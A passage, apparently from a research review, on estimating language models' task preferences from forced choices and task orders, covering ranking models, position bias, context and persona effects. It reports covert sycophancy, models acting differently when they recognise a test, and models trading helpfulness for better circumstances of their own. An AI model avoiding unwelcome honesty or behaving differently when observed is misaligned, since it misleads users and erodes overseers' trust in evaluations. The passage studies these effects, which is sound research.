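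There would be plenty of data, since each persona made about 7,000 choices if the lists average about 15 tasks. However, choices within a schedule affect each other, so an analyst should treat the 500 schedules as the independent units. Shuffling the lists would also be worthwhile, because they were plausible workdays, and a model that followed one from the top might have been following a sensible plan rather than just favouring whatever came first.

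The analyst would also have to account for the time of day. The prompt included the current time, and lunch is presumably more appealing at noon than at nine, so its weight relative to other tasks would change during the run. Adding a term that equals 1 for lunch near midday and 0 otherwise would handle the most obvious case.

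## Experiments in which models choose between tasks

A rank-ordered logit can separate a persona's liking for social tasks from its tendency to do tasks in the order listed, but it still describes only which tasks the model does sooner. A forced choice between two tasks gives stronger evidence of what the model favours, because the model drops the task it doesn't choose instead of postponing it.

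But a forced choice can't show whether an agent would leave a disliked task until last or get it over with first. Some preferences may not affect order at all. For example, a model that would rather convert 20 temperatures than 40 can reduce its work by picking the smaller task in a forced choice, but if both tasks are on a to-do list, it has the same amount of work in either order.

Forced choices predict task order better when the agent doesn't expect to finish its list. They also show which features of a task, such as tedium or a risk of harm, affect a model's choices. An analyst could add these features to a rank-ordered logit to estimate whether each one moves a task earlier or later.

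### Short and long versions of the same task

Wang and colleagues ran three forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten providers. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and fairly old, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

In the first experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items, then did the one it chose. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 choices, most of which ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160.

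A model might pick the short version just because it writes less that way. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues measured each task's length in tokens and fitted a curve for each model and kind of task:

P(model picks the short version) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

Here T is the average number of tokens that the short version takes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths typical for that model, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A positive difference, which they call tedium aversion, means that the model avoids extra tedious work more than extra creative work of the same length.

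Tedium aversion was stronger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a standard index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The trend in models without reasoning came mainly from more capable models choosing shorter tedious tasks, while in reasoning models it also came from more capable models choosing longer creative ones.

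Boredom could explain these choices, but so could a dislike of errors. All three tedious tasks have answers that can be wrong, while all three creative tasks are open-ended. A model might choose 80 conversions over 160 because a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake, but it has no similar reason to write fewer metaphors. Testing tedious tasks without a right answer, or creative tasks with strict rules, would help to distinguish a dislike of tedium from a dislike of errors.

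### Questions and jobs

In the second experiment, the model picked one question from each pair and answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 were real ones from the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were synthetic and formed a tenth category that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To produce these, they let models write about any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a question that could have prompted each piece. Each model received 900 pairs.

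The results are in Elo points, a scale best known from chess. An Elo score is the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry weight, scaled so that 400 points is a tenfold difference in weight. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points. A 600-point gap is a weight ratio of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance of picking the preferred category. Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, followed by concept explanations and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements scored well below average in all 20 models. The models' rankings were mostly similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between their category scores.

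The leisure result is striking because leisure questions mostly ask for abstract reflection, which users rarely need. When the 20 models wrote freely, an annotating model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". But a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while the others came from real users, so the result could partly reflect who wrote the questions rather than their topic. Wang and colleagues told Llama to imitate the messy style of real questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Leisure questions written by people would be a useful check.

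A further analysis broke 514 questions down into 15 features. Explicit obscenity had the strongest effect, lowering a question's score by 463 points. Questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome lost 310 points, so a model would pick one only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, in which the model avoids having to disappoint the user instead of flattering them. Questions that a model could answer very helpfully gained 204 points, and those with a high risk of harm lost 120.

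These figures depend on labels that the models themselves supplied. Agreement between the 20 models across all the features was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main analysis compares each model's choices with its own labels, so a model that avoids a question for some other reason might also be more likely to label it uncomfortable. Using the majority label instead gives a similar overall pattern but changes individual effects, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.64. Wang and colleagues think the disagreement strengthens their case, because a model avoids a question most when it has itself labelled the question uncomfortable, but the same pattern would appear if the label partly reflected the avoidance.

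The third experiment is the closest to an agent's to-do list. It used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional work, with 20 from each of nine industries. The model chose one of two tasks and began work on it. To save money, the researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens, which the model could not have known when it chose. Professional, scientific and technical work scored highest, while real estate, retail, and finance and insurance scored below average.

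The models agreed less about jobs than about questions. The median rank correlation between their industry scores was 0.53, and a few pairs of models had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one. Models tended to resemble others of similar capability. When given free time, the models wrote very similar essays, but their activities differed when they had a terminal and web access. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. An analyst studying a working agent should therefore be wary of using weights measured on another model.

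Comparisons between individual tasks are also limited. The researchers numbered the tasks in each industry from 1 to 20, and models only compared tasks with the same number, so a task numbered 3 was never compared with a task numbered 7, even indirectly. Each set of same-numbered tasks covers all nine industries, so the industry averages are sound, but a penalty that the researchers added to the fit determines how scores compare between sets. The penalty serves the same purpose as the prior that gives finite weights to an agent that always repeats one order.

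### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Before this work, the best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences came from stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The answers had no consequences. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less.

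Wang and colleagues replicated both trends with choices that the models had to act on. They counted cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. On the Quora questions, the rate of cycles fell as capability rose (correlation −0.67). The strength of preferences, measured by how far the fitted choice probabilities were from 50%, rose with capability (0.51). Strength also rose with capability on the GDPval tasks (0.55). All these trends kept the same direction when the capability index was replaced with six other measures, including release date.

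The two trends are related. All the models ran at a temperature of 1, so even one with perfectly stable weights would sometimes choose in a cycle by chance. This would happen in 18% of triplets with weights of 4, 2 and 1, but in under 2% with weights of 100, 10 and 1. A model whose choices became less random would therefore show both stronger preferences and fewer cycles, even if its values had not become more orderly. A better test of coherence would compare each model's rate of cycles with the rate expected from its own weights.

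Position bias also adds cycles. If a model always picks the first option and the researchers shuffle the order, its choices are effectively random, and a quarter of triplets will be cycles. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the most biased models, those that would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally good. For the questions, the correlation with capability weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. It stayed statistically significant, but the rank correlation, −0.43, did not. For the GDPval tasks, the correlation among 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

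Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because they consider a model that chooses in cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model, but it is less convincing for inferring priorities, because an analyst can shuffle the options and adjust for position. For this purpose, the GDPval results provide little evidence that more capable models rank kinds of work more consistently.

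Others have now found the link between capability and coherence with new tasks, more models and real choices, but it is firmer for questions than for jobs. The link also concerns only how coherent models are compared with each other. Yamin and colleagues, who compared models' stated and revealed preferences, found only moderate coherence within the models they tested.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

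Anthropic measures a model's task preferences before release and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For the 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had the model choose between two tasks at a time. The options also included doing nothing, which was scored as zero, and doing anything the model liked. Comparing tasks with doing nothing makes the scores easier to interpret, because a model that must pick one of two tasks may dislike both.

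Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. It also preferred free-choice tasks to ordinary ones, though less strongly, and weakly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. Anthropic found no measurable preference between topics, such as science and the arts, or between types of task, such as coding and recalling facts.

Later models leaned towards difficult work. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic was by then using 3,600 synthetic tasks, and that the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that it could explore on its own. *Fable and Mythos*,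 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that its successor, Mythos 5, had the strongest preference yet for difficult, beneficial and "generative" tasks, which involve inventing something instead of reproducing existing knowledge. But Anthropic changed its tasks and methods between 2025 and 2026, which may explain part of the apparent switch from easy to hard tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two tests. The first uses families of tasks that vary in one respect, such as difficulty, harmfulness or stakes, and are otherwise as similar as possible. The model chooses between each version and the same set of reference tasks, which gives a slope showing how much its preference changes with, for example, each step up in difficulty. The second test is a 50-round tournament of paired choices among 3,640 realistic tasks, which gives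 every task an Elo score.

The first test handles the labelling problem better than sorting existing questions by their features. Existing questions with a high risk of harm might also be badly written or upsetting, and it is hard to adjust for every such difference. Changing only the risk of harm makes these differences less likely to explain a model's choices, provided that the new version is otherwise the same.

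Aversion to harm was the largest effect that all the models shared. Mythos 5.1 also strongly preferred generative tasks and tasks in which its decisions affected the final result. It slightly preferred to choose its own method even when the result would be the same. It also slightly preferred harder tasks, but this preference declined for the hardest ones, more than it did for Mythos 5. A rank-ordered logit with a single coefficient for difficulty would miss a preference that rises with difficulty and then falls.

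Mythos 5.1 preferred high-stakes tasks more strongly than Mythos 5 or Opus 5 did. Its 20 highest-rated tasks included urgent personal requests, mathematical problems with deadlines, and questions about AI alignment and introspection. Opus 5's favourites, by contrast, included constrained mathematics and inventing languages. The lowest-rated tasks were similar for all the models and included covert sabotage, harassment and disinformation.

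A preference for urgent work would be especially hard to recognise from task order. If Mythos 5.1 did the task with the nearest deadline first, that would look like ordinary good scheduling. An analyst would have to check whether it still did urgent-sounding tasks early when the order didn't affect whether anything was late.

The card also reports trades in which Anthropic offered the model improvements in its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, in exchange for being less helpful or less harmless. Mythos 5.1 chose the improvement in 25% of the trades involving helpfulness, compared with 14% to 41% for other models. It almost never accepted an improvement that would cause more harm than a brief annoyance. Trades like these show roughly how much of one thing a model would give up for another, which a simple preference between two tasks does not.

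Anthropic cautions that model character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare may all affect its results, and that it cannot yet separate their effects. In describing the two task tests, it doesn't mention the models carrying out the tasks they chose, which Wang and colleagues' experiments required. In November, Anthropic published a newer card, for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's section on model welfare contained few surprises.

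### The Claude 4 tasks in a different format

The Opus 4 card listed the model's five most preferred and five least preferred tasks. The favourites included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, while the least preferred included sabotaging nuclear power plants and writing a narrative that denies the Holocaust. An independent researcher later reused these tasks, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like", to test how stable such preferences are.

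The researcher offered pairs of these options to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using five wordings of the question. In one condition, the models could answer in free text, and another model worked out which option they had chosen, if any. In the other, they had to return one of the two options in a fixed format. The models only had to choose a task, not do it.

Each task's score had the same sign, meaning better or worse than doing nothing, for both models and in both formats. The size of the preferences was much less stable, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap. One reason for caution is that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left fewer comparisons for estimating those tasks' scores. The researcher also suggests that free text may give a model more room to reason before it chooses.

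Getting the same signs is a fairly easy test to pass with tasks this extreme, because nearly any model trained to refuse dangerous requests would prefer the water filter to the nuclear sabotage. Preferences between tasks such as writing a report and fixing a bug would probably be much weaker, and a change of format that alters the size of a strong preference might reverse a weak one.

In a second part of the experiment, which comes closer to task order, each option was a sequence of two tasks, such as the sea creature followed by the water filter. A sequence's score correlated with the sum of its two tasks' scores, but far from perfectly. For Haiku, doing nothing scored below many single tasks but above sequences made up of those same tasks. This could mean that Haiku disfavors extra work, or only that longer options change how it answers.

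The same design could test order directly, by having a model choose between "report, then email" and "email, then report". Both options involve the same work, so they differ only in order.

### Dispositions or by-products

The main evidence that models have stable dispositions is that different experiments agree. Wang and colleagues used Quora questions and professional tasks, and Anthropic used its own synthetic tasks, but both found that models avoid harm and favour helpful tasks. Some less obvious results also match. Wang and colleagues found that models like answering people who sound distressed, and Mythos 5.1 favoured urgent personal requests. Models also liked abstract reflection in one set of experiments and questions about AI introspection in the other. This much overlap would be surprising if each finding came only from the quirks of one prompt.

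The experiments show less clearly what exactly the models prefer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be responding to something correlated with the labels. For example, the real estate tasks might have longer descriptions or need more attached files than the scientific ones, and a model that avoided long descriptions would then seem to dislike real estate. Researchers could help settle this by giving a model the same spreadsheet task twice, presented once as work for an estate agent and once as work for a laboratory.

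Wang and colleagues also argue that many of the preferences are "emergent", because developers had no evident reason to train models to avoid tedious work or real estate. But the researchers had no access to base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, so they couldn't tell whether a preference came from the text a model first learned from or from later training. A preference that nobody intended could still be a side effect of training on something else.

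The wording of the prompts also matters. The Quora prompt asked which question the model would "prefer to answer", and the GDPval prompt also asked for a preference. A model might respond by describing the tastes a thoughtful assistant would plausibly have, and then do the task that matches. This objection applies less to the tedium experiment, whose prompt only told the model to pick a task and complete it. That experiment is also the better guide to how an agent treats a to-do list, because the agent usually isn't asked what it prefers, though the measured effect may not change the order of a list.

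Finally, a model may choose differently because it recognises a test. Haiku sometimes did, turning down two harmful options and writing that they seemed designed to see whether it would cooperate. Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem in their experiments, because the model has to do the task it chooses and there is rarely an obvious right answer. Their argument is convincing for a choice between crossword clues and metaphors, but not for harmful tasks, where any model can tell which choice its developer would approve of.

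Evidence from other kinds of test suggests the problem could be substantial. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice or action, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits didn't test choices between ordinary tasks, so the rate for those choices could be much lower.

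## Experiments on how context changes the choice

A context effect is a change in choice caused by how the options are presented or which other options appear with them, rather than by the options themselves. A model's choice between tasks can depend on their position in the list, the other tasks on the list, the wording, the model's persona and what the model has just done. Each kind of effect distorts a fitted Plackett–Luce weight differently.

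### Position in the list

Suppose an agent favours a report over a bug fix by 4 to 1, but being at the top of the list multiplies a task's weight by five. If the user always lists the report first, the odds in its favour rise to 20 to 1. If the user always lists the bug fix first, the odds become 5 to 4 in favour of the bug fix, so the fitted weights rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

Shuffling the list corrects the ranking but makes the preference look too weak. The agent picks the report in 95% of runs when it is listed first and in 44% when it isn't. The average is 70%, which implies a weight ratio of only 2.3 to 1. Adding a term for position recovers the true ratio of 4 to 1. The odds of picking the report are about 20 to 1 when it is listed first and 4 to 5 when it isn't. Multiplying these odds cancels the position effect, and the square root of the product, 16, is the true ratio.

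At a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness, the same agent would always pick whichever task was on top, so it would look indifferent despite its 4 to 1 preference. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found this pattern in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded. Each model was asked which of two résumés was stronger, or which of two colours would better suit a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality, and the models saw every pair in both orders. At a temperature of 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier. At a temperature of 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a significant preference for one colour.

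Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if it is real but position can override it, and robust if the model picks the same option in both orders even at a temperature of 0. Favoring a position does little harm when it only breaks ties, but when it overrides a fragile preference, the model chooses the option it prefers less. In one case, a model picked one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other once the temperature was high enough to reveal the difference.

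The models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the top two quality tiers and the second in the bottom two. With three options, it sometimes favoured the middle one, and at a temperature of 0 it always chose the middle colour in one tier. If agents treated to-do lists this way, they would start at the top of a list of appealing tasks and further down a list of dull ones. A single position coefficient would average these tendencies and could be close to zero.

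These results probably overstate how much position matters in general, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither option consistently won. The effect varies widely in other experiments. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between texts, and found that position decided 8% to 84% of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. In *PerSo* (2026), which tested judgements about persuasion, twelve of fifteen models picked the first option 45% to 58% of the time, while the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. An analyst therefore has to measure position bias for each model and kind of choice.

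The bias may also come from an option's label. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that a label such as "A" can influence models' choices more than an option's place in the list does. If an agent names its next task by number and task 1 is always at the top, shuffling the tasks doesn't separate the two effects, but assigning the labels at random does.

### What an agent looks up first

The clearest evidence about working agents comes from *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026). They gave agents customer-service and office tasks with two useful pieces of information, either of which the agent could look up first. Each agent worked with a plan that put one first, an otherwise identical plan that put the other first, or no plan. The main study covered 160 tasks and 3,200 runs, most of which stopped at the first relevant lookup.

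On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Switching the plan from A-first to B-first therefore changed the rate by over 90 points. The A-first plan differed from no plan by only 6 points because the agent already tended to look up A first by default. Someone who made only that second comparison might conclude that the agent barely responds to priorities, which is the mistake the title refers to.

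Li and colleagues then tested where the default came from. In 2,160 further runs on 40 tasks, they reversed the list of a customer's orders or reservations without changing anything else. With no plan, Luna had looked up the first-listed retail order first in 96.7% of runs. When that order moved to the end of the list, Luna never looked it up first. Across three models and two kinds of customer service, reversing the list lowered the rate at which models chose the originally first record by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. Switching the stated priority changed the choice by 96.7 to 100 points, whichever way the list was ordered.

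A Plackett–Luce model fitted only to the original lists would have given Luna's favourite record odds of about 29 to 1, almost entirely because of its position. The agents had little reason to prefer either record, so working down the list was sensible. The experiment shows that position can produce a very regular order when nothing else decides it. It doesn't show that position would outweigh a strong preference, and a single sentence stating a priority was usually enough to override the effect of position.

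### What else is on the list

In an experiment with investment portfolios, Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones on six conditions for stable preferences. A perfect score is 1. Each portfolio had an expected return and a level of risk, and the model named its choice with a single letter. Except in the test with identical portfolios, the researchers corrected for position by swapping the labels and combining the results, as in the report and bug example.

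| Condition | What the test checks | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours higher return with lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Its preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Its choices between pairs do not form cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It splits evenly between identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
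| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, meaning that on average they gave one label at least 95% of the probability. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the result is the same whichever label the model picks. It matters more for task order, because two equally appealing tasks are still different tasks, and a strong position bias would make one look like a clear favourite.

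In the test with a third portfolio, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to about a fifteenfold change, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of less than 20%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences does not.

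The scores give little support to their suggestion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to extra options vary together and are closely related. The correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the worst possible score on identical portfolios but scored 0.802 with the extra option. Correcting for position therefore may not remove the effect of the other options on the list.

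An irrelevant option can reverse a choice. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), for one ordering of the candidates for a nursing job, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target candidate was close to zero in the control condition and almost one in the treatment condition. Other orderings gave very different results.

Violations of independence make it harder to infer priorities from task orders because the set of remaining tasks shrinks at every step. If the odds of choosing the report over the bug are 8 to 1 on a full list and 2 to 1 when only those two remain, no single ratio describes both choices. The fitted ratio falls somewhere between them, depending on how often each set occurred, and may not predict the agent's choices from a different list.

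### Wording and the form of the question

The weight fitted to a task can depend on how the task is described. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written prompts, so a carefully described report could get a higher weight than the same report requested in a hasty note. The size of wording effects varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

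Asking for the same preference in a different form can also change the answer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked how much the user would value particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but their answers allow a strict test because they are all in dollars.

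Ford and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about a user's preferences were consistent. Suppose the model judges that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and both cost $250. When asked how much B's price would have to change to make the user indifferent, the model should answer that it would have to fall by $100. The researchers compared answers to these two kinds of question. They also checked whether a direct comparison of A and B matched the sum of two comparisons, A with a third option and that option with B. Finally, they gave the items the values that best fitted all the answers and measured the remaining disagreement.

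The inconsistencies were large and persistent in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions would not remove them, because the averages also differ. An analyst who combines a model's ratings of tasks with its task orders should first fit each separately, since the two may not share a scale.

### Persona

Newsham and Prince's extraversion personas changed the order of a day's tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much a persona changes preferences between tasks and looked for the cause inside the model. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, in random order, and had them choose which to complete. They then estimated each task's value separately for different personas.

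An "evil" persona's values had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. This is closer to no relationship than to a reversal, so the assistant's preferences would be almost no help in predicting the evil persona's choices. Pooling runs from personas with opposite preferences would hide those preferences, as it does for an agent with several modes.

The personas shared some internal structure. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict how much the default assistant valued each task. When applied to the evil persona's activity, the same probe predicted that persona's values with a correlation of 0.243, even though the assistant's values were slightly negatively correlated with them. On Gemma, the researchers could also change choices by adding the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task and subtracting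 it on the other. Averaged over six personas, this moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

The probe therefore seems to track what the current persona favours, but far from perfectly. Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear evidence of one. An agent's fitted weights are best treated as describing the model together with its system instructions, so the analyst should fit them again if a company changes those instructions.

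### What the agent has already done

An agent that has just finished a writing task may continue with another (momentum) or turn to something different (variety). It may also group similar tasks because switching between them takes time (batching). Most forced-choice experiments cannot measure any of these effects. Buchanan and Foster, for instance, asked every question in a fresh session.

Suppose an agent begins a list with weights of 4 for a report, 1 for documentation and 1 for a bug. After it completes either writing task, the weight of the other is multiplied by five. Since the agent usually starts with the report, the documentation usually comes second. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to many such runs would give weights of about 8 for the report, 2.7 for the documentation and 1 for the bug. The documentation seems far more important than the bug, although the agent would be equally likely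 to start with either.

Momentum can also have no effect on the fitted weights. With two writing tasks and two coding tasks, all equally appealing at first, each task comes first equally often and the fitted weights are equal. Yet the agent follows a task with another of the same kind 71% of the time, compared with 33% if it had no momentum. A rank-ordered logit would reveal this pattern if it included a term for whether each task is the same kind as the one before. The term's coefficient would be positive if the agent had momentum or batched its tasks, and negative if it sought variety.

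A positive term for doing similar tasks in a row could also come from an agent that favours writing in some runs and coding in others. To rule this out, the analyst can assign the first task at random. If agents that had to start with a bug then do more coding than agents that had to start with writing, the first task has affected the order. If an agent groups similar tasks for efficiency, it should do so less when they share less material, such as when two bugs are in unrelated codebases rather than the same one.

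### Ranking models that allow for context

The contextual repeated selection model relaxes the assumption that a task keeps the same weight throughout. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, first presented the model in 2020. Like Plackett–Luce, it treats an order as a series of choices from the remaining set, but every other task in that set can raise or lower a task's appeal:

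weight of task i in set S = exp(sum of u(i, j) over every other task j in S)

The probability of picking a task is still its weight divided by the total weight. The number u(i, j) measures how the presence of task j affects the appeal of task i, and it can differ from u(j, i). Plackett–Luce is the special case in which each task affects all the others equally.

The example with two writing and two coding tasks fits this model. If u is −1.6 between tasks of the same kind and 0 otherwise, each task starts with a weight of exp(−1.6), or about 0.2, because one other task of its kind is available. When the agent finishes one writing task, the other becomes the only one of its kind and its weight rises to 1, while each coding task stays at 0.2. The agent therefore picks the second writing task next with probability 1/1.4, or 71%.

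This flexibility requires much more data. For ten tasks, Plackett–Luce has 10 weights, while the contextual model has 10 × 9 = 90 directed interactions. A hundred complete runs contain 900 choices, which is about 90 for each weight but only 10 for each interaction. Seshadri and colleagues proved that the expected squared error for Plackett–Luce is at most proportional to the number of tasks divided by the number of runs. Their simulations suggest that the error for the contextual model is closer to proportional to the squared number of tasks divided by the number of runs. Ignoring constants, the contextual model would then need about ten times as many runs as Plackett–Luce to reach a similar error on ten tasks.

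The model can be made smaller by describing each task with two short lists of numbers and calculating the interactions from them. With one number in each list, ten tasks need 20 parameters. With four they need 80, only slightly fewer than the full model, and with eight they need 160, which is more than the full model. For a short to-do list, a rank-ordered logit with a few well-chosen terms will often use the data better.

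The contextual model predicted new rankings better than Plackett–Luce on most of the data Seshadri and colleagues tried. For rankings of sushi, the average log-likelihood improved by 0.77, which means a typical ranking was about twice as probable under the contextual model. In three elections, the model was no better at predicting voters' first choices but much better at predicting the next few. They suggest that many voters list one party's candidates together, which resembles an agent batching similar tasks. On one collection of datasets, the extra parameters did not improve predictions.

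*Choosing to Rank* (2018), an earlier version of the work, notes that the underlying choice model is not a random utility model. With the contextual model, the analyst also cannot tell whether the documentation became more appealing because the agent finished the report or because the report was no longer on the list. The two always happen together if every run starts with the same list, but the analyst can separate them by sometimes leaving the report off the list from the start.

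### Designing runs to separate the effects

Shuffling the list on every run and adding a position term to the model control for the effect of a task's position. The position term should use the task's place in the remaining list, because a task moves up as the agent completes those above it. Offering random subsets of the tasks shows how the choice depends on what else is available, and paraphrasing each description several times shows how much of a task's estimated weight comes from the wording.

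With a long list, random shuffles may put some tasks near the top more often than others. A Latin square avoids this with a set of orders in which every task appears once in every position, so ten tasks need only ten orders. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this design with ten options, 17 models and 2,182 dilemmas, and found that choices were spread almost evenly over the positions. The researchers attribute this to the design, but a Latin square only spreads the effect of position bias evenly across the options, without removing the bias from the model. The even spread suggests that the models had little position bias overall, or that opposite biases cancelled out when the analysis pooled all 17.

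*Style over Story* (2025) shuffled 200 options on every run and repeated the experiment under five framings of the prompt. For an agent, the analyst should test each task order with each wording where possible. If the user always uses the polite wording when the report is listed first, varying both will not separate the effect of order from the effect of wording.

### Noise, or no stable preference?

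Researchers disagree about what it means when a model changes its choice because the options were swapped. *Utility Engineering* treats this as an expression of indifference. A model with no preference that must answer A or B may always answer A. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, and the researchers found that preferences estimated this way predicted new choices better.

Other results suggest that position mostly adds noise that can be removed. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), swapping the order changed about 9% of a model's choices, but the scores estimated from the two orders correlated at 0.982. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) had models choose between conflicting descriptions of a task, and found that position had the largest effect where the models had little preference between the two kinds of description.

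But a 50–50 average does not show that a model is indifferent. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 40 answers to each, swapping the option labels half the time. They counted a model as position-locked on a dilemma if it mostly gave the same letter whichever way the options were labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the ordinary developer interface, and 22% with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100% to 22% when it could reason before answering, and its choices became much more decisive.

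If the locked answers had expressed indifference, reasoning should not have produced such clear choices. Won and colleagues claim only that the locked answers measured position, not that the answers given with reasoning are the models' true preferences. They recommend reporting the share of locked items alongside any estimate. That share needs a baseline, since an indifferent model would look locked on about a third of the dilemmas by chance.

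This weakens the claim that position effects simply express indifference, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences. Yin and colleagues' colour experiment found preferences despite an almost total position bias. Inconsistency that remains when position and wording stay fixed would be better evidence against a single stable ranking.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the choices of seven open models fit a single set of values. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, with 50 items of each kind, and saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings. If a model has one set of values with independent noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this rule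 more than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The estimated number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. The highest estimates are less certain because the analysis allowed at most five rankings, and the method recovered five less reliably in simulations. Correlated noise could also produce similar violations.

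Such violations can have causes other than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third most populous of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in another, which looks like confusion about a fact. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four subjects, so a model does not always have several.

The two sides partly answer different questions. An agent can have a stable preference and still be influenced by where tasks appear in a list. An analyst can often remove this position effect by showing each list in both its original and reversed order, sampling repeatedly, and adding a position term to the model. If the corrected weights still fail to predict the agent's choices in new list orders, a single set of weights is the wrong model. If position decides every choice between two tasks, the data do not show which task the agent favours, and the analyst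 should record the preference as unknown instead of equal.

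## Whether inferred priorities predict other behaviour

Weights fitted to an agent's past task orders are more useful if they also predict behaviour the analyst didn't use to fit them. Otherwise, they may only summarise those orders. The easiest test is to predict a new choice of the same kind, such as the order in which the agent completes a reshuffled list. Predicting its choices in a different setting, or how they will change after a new instruction, is harder. An inferred priority might also predict behaviour that isn't a choice between options, such as how well the agent does the work.

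Researchers have tried all of these tests on language models, though mostly with choices between options and not with task orders.

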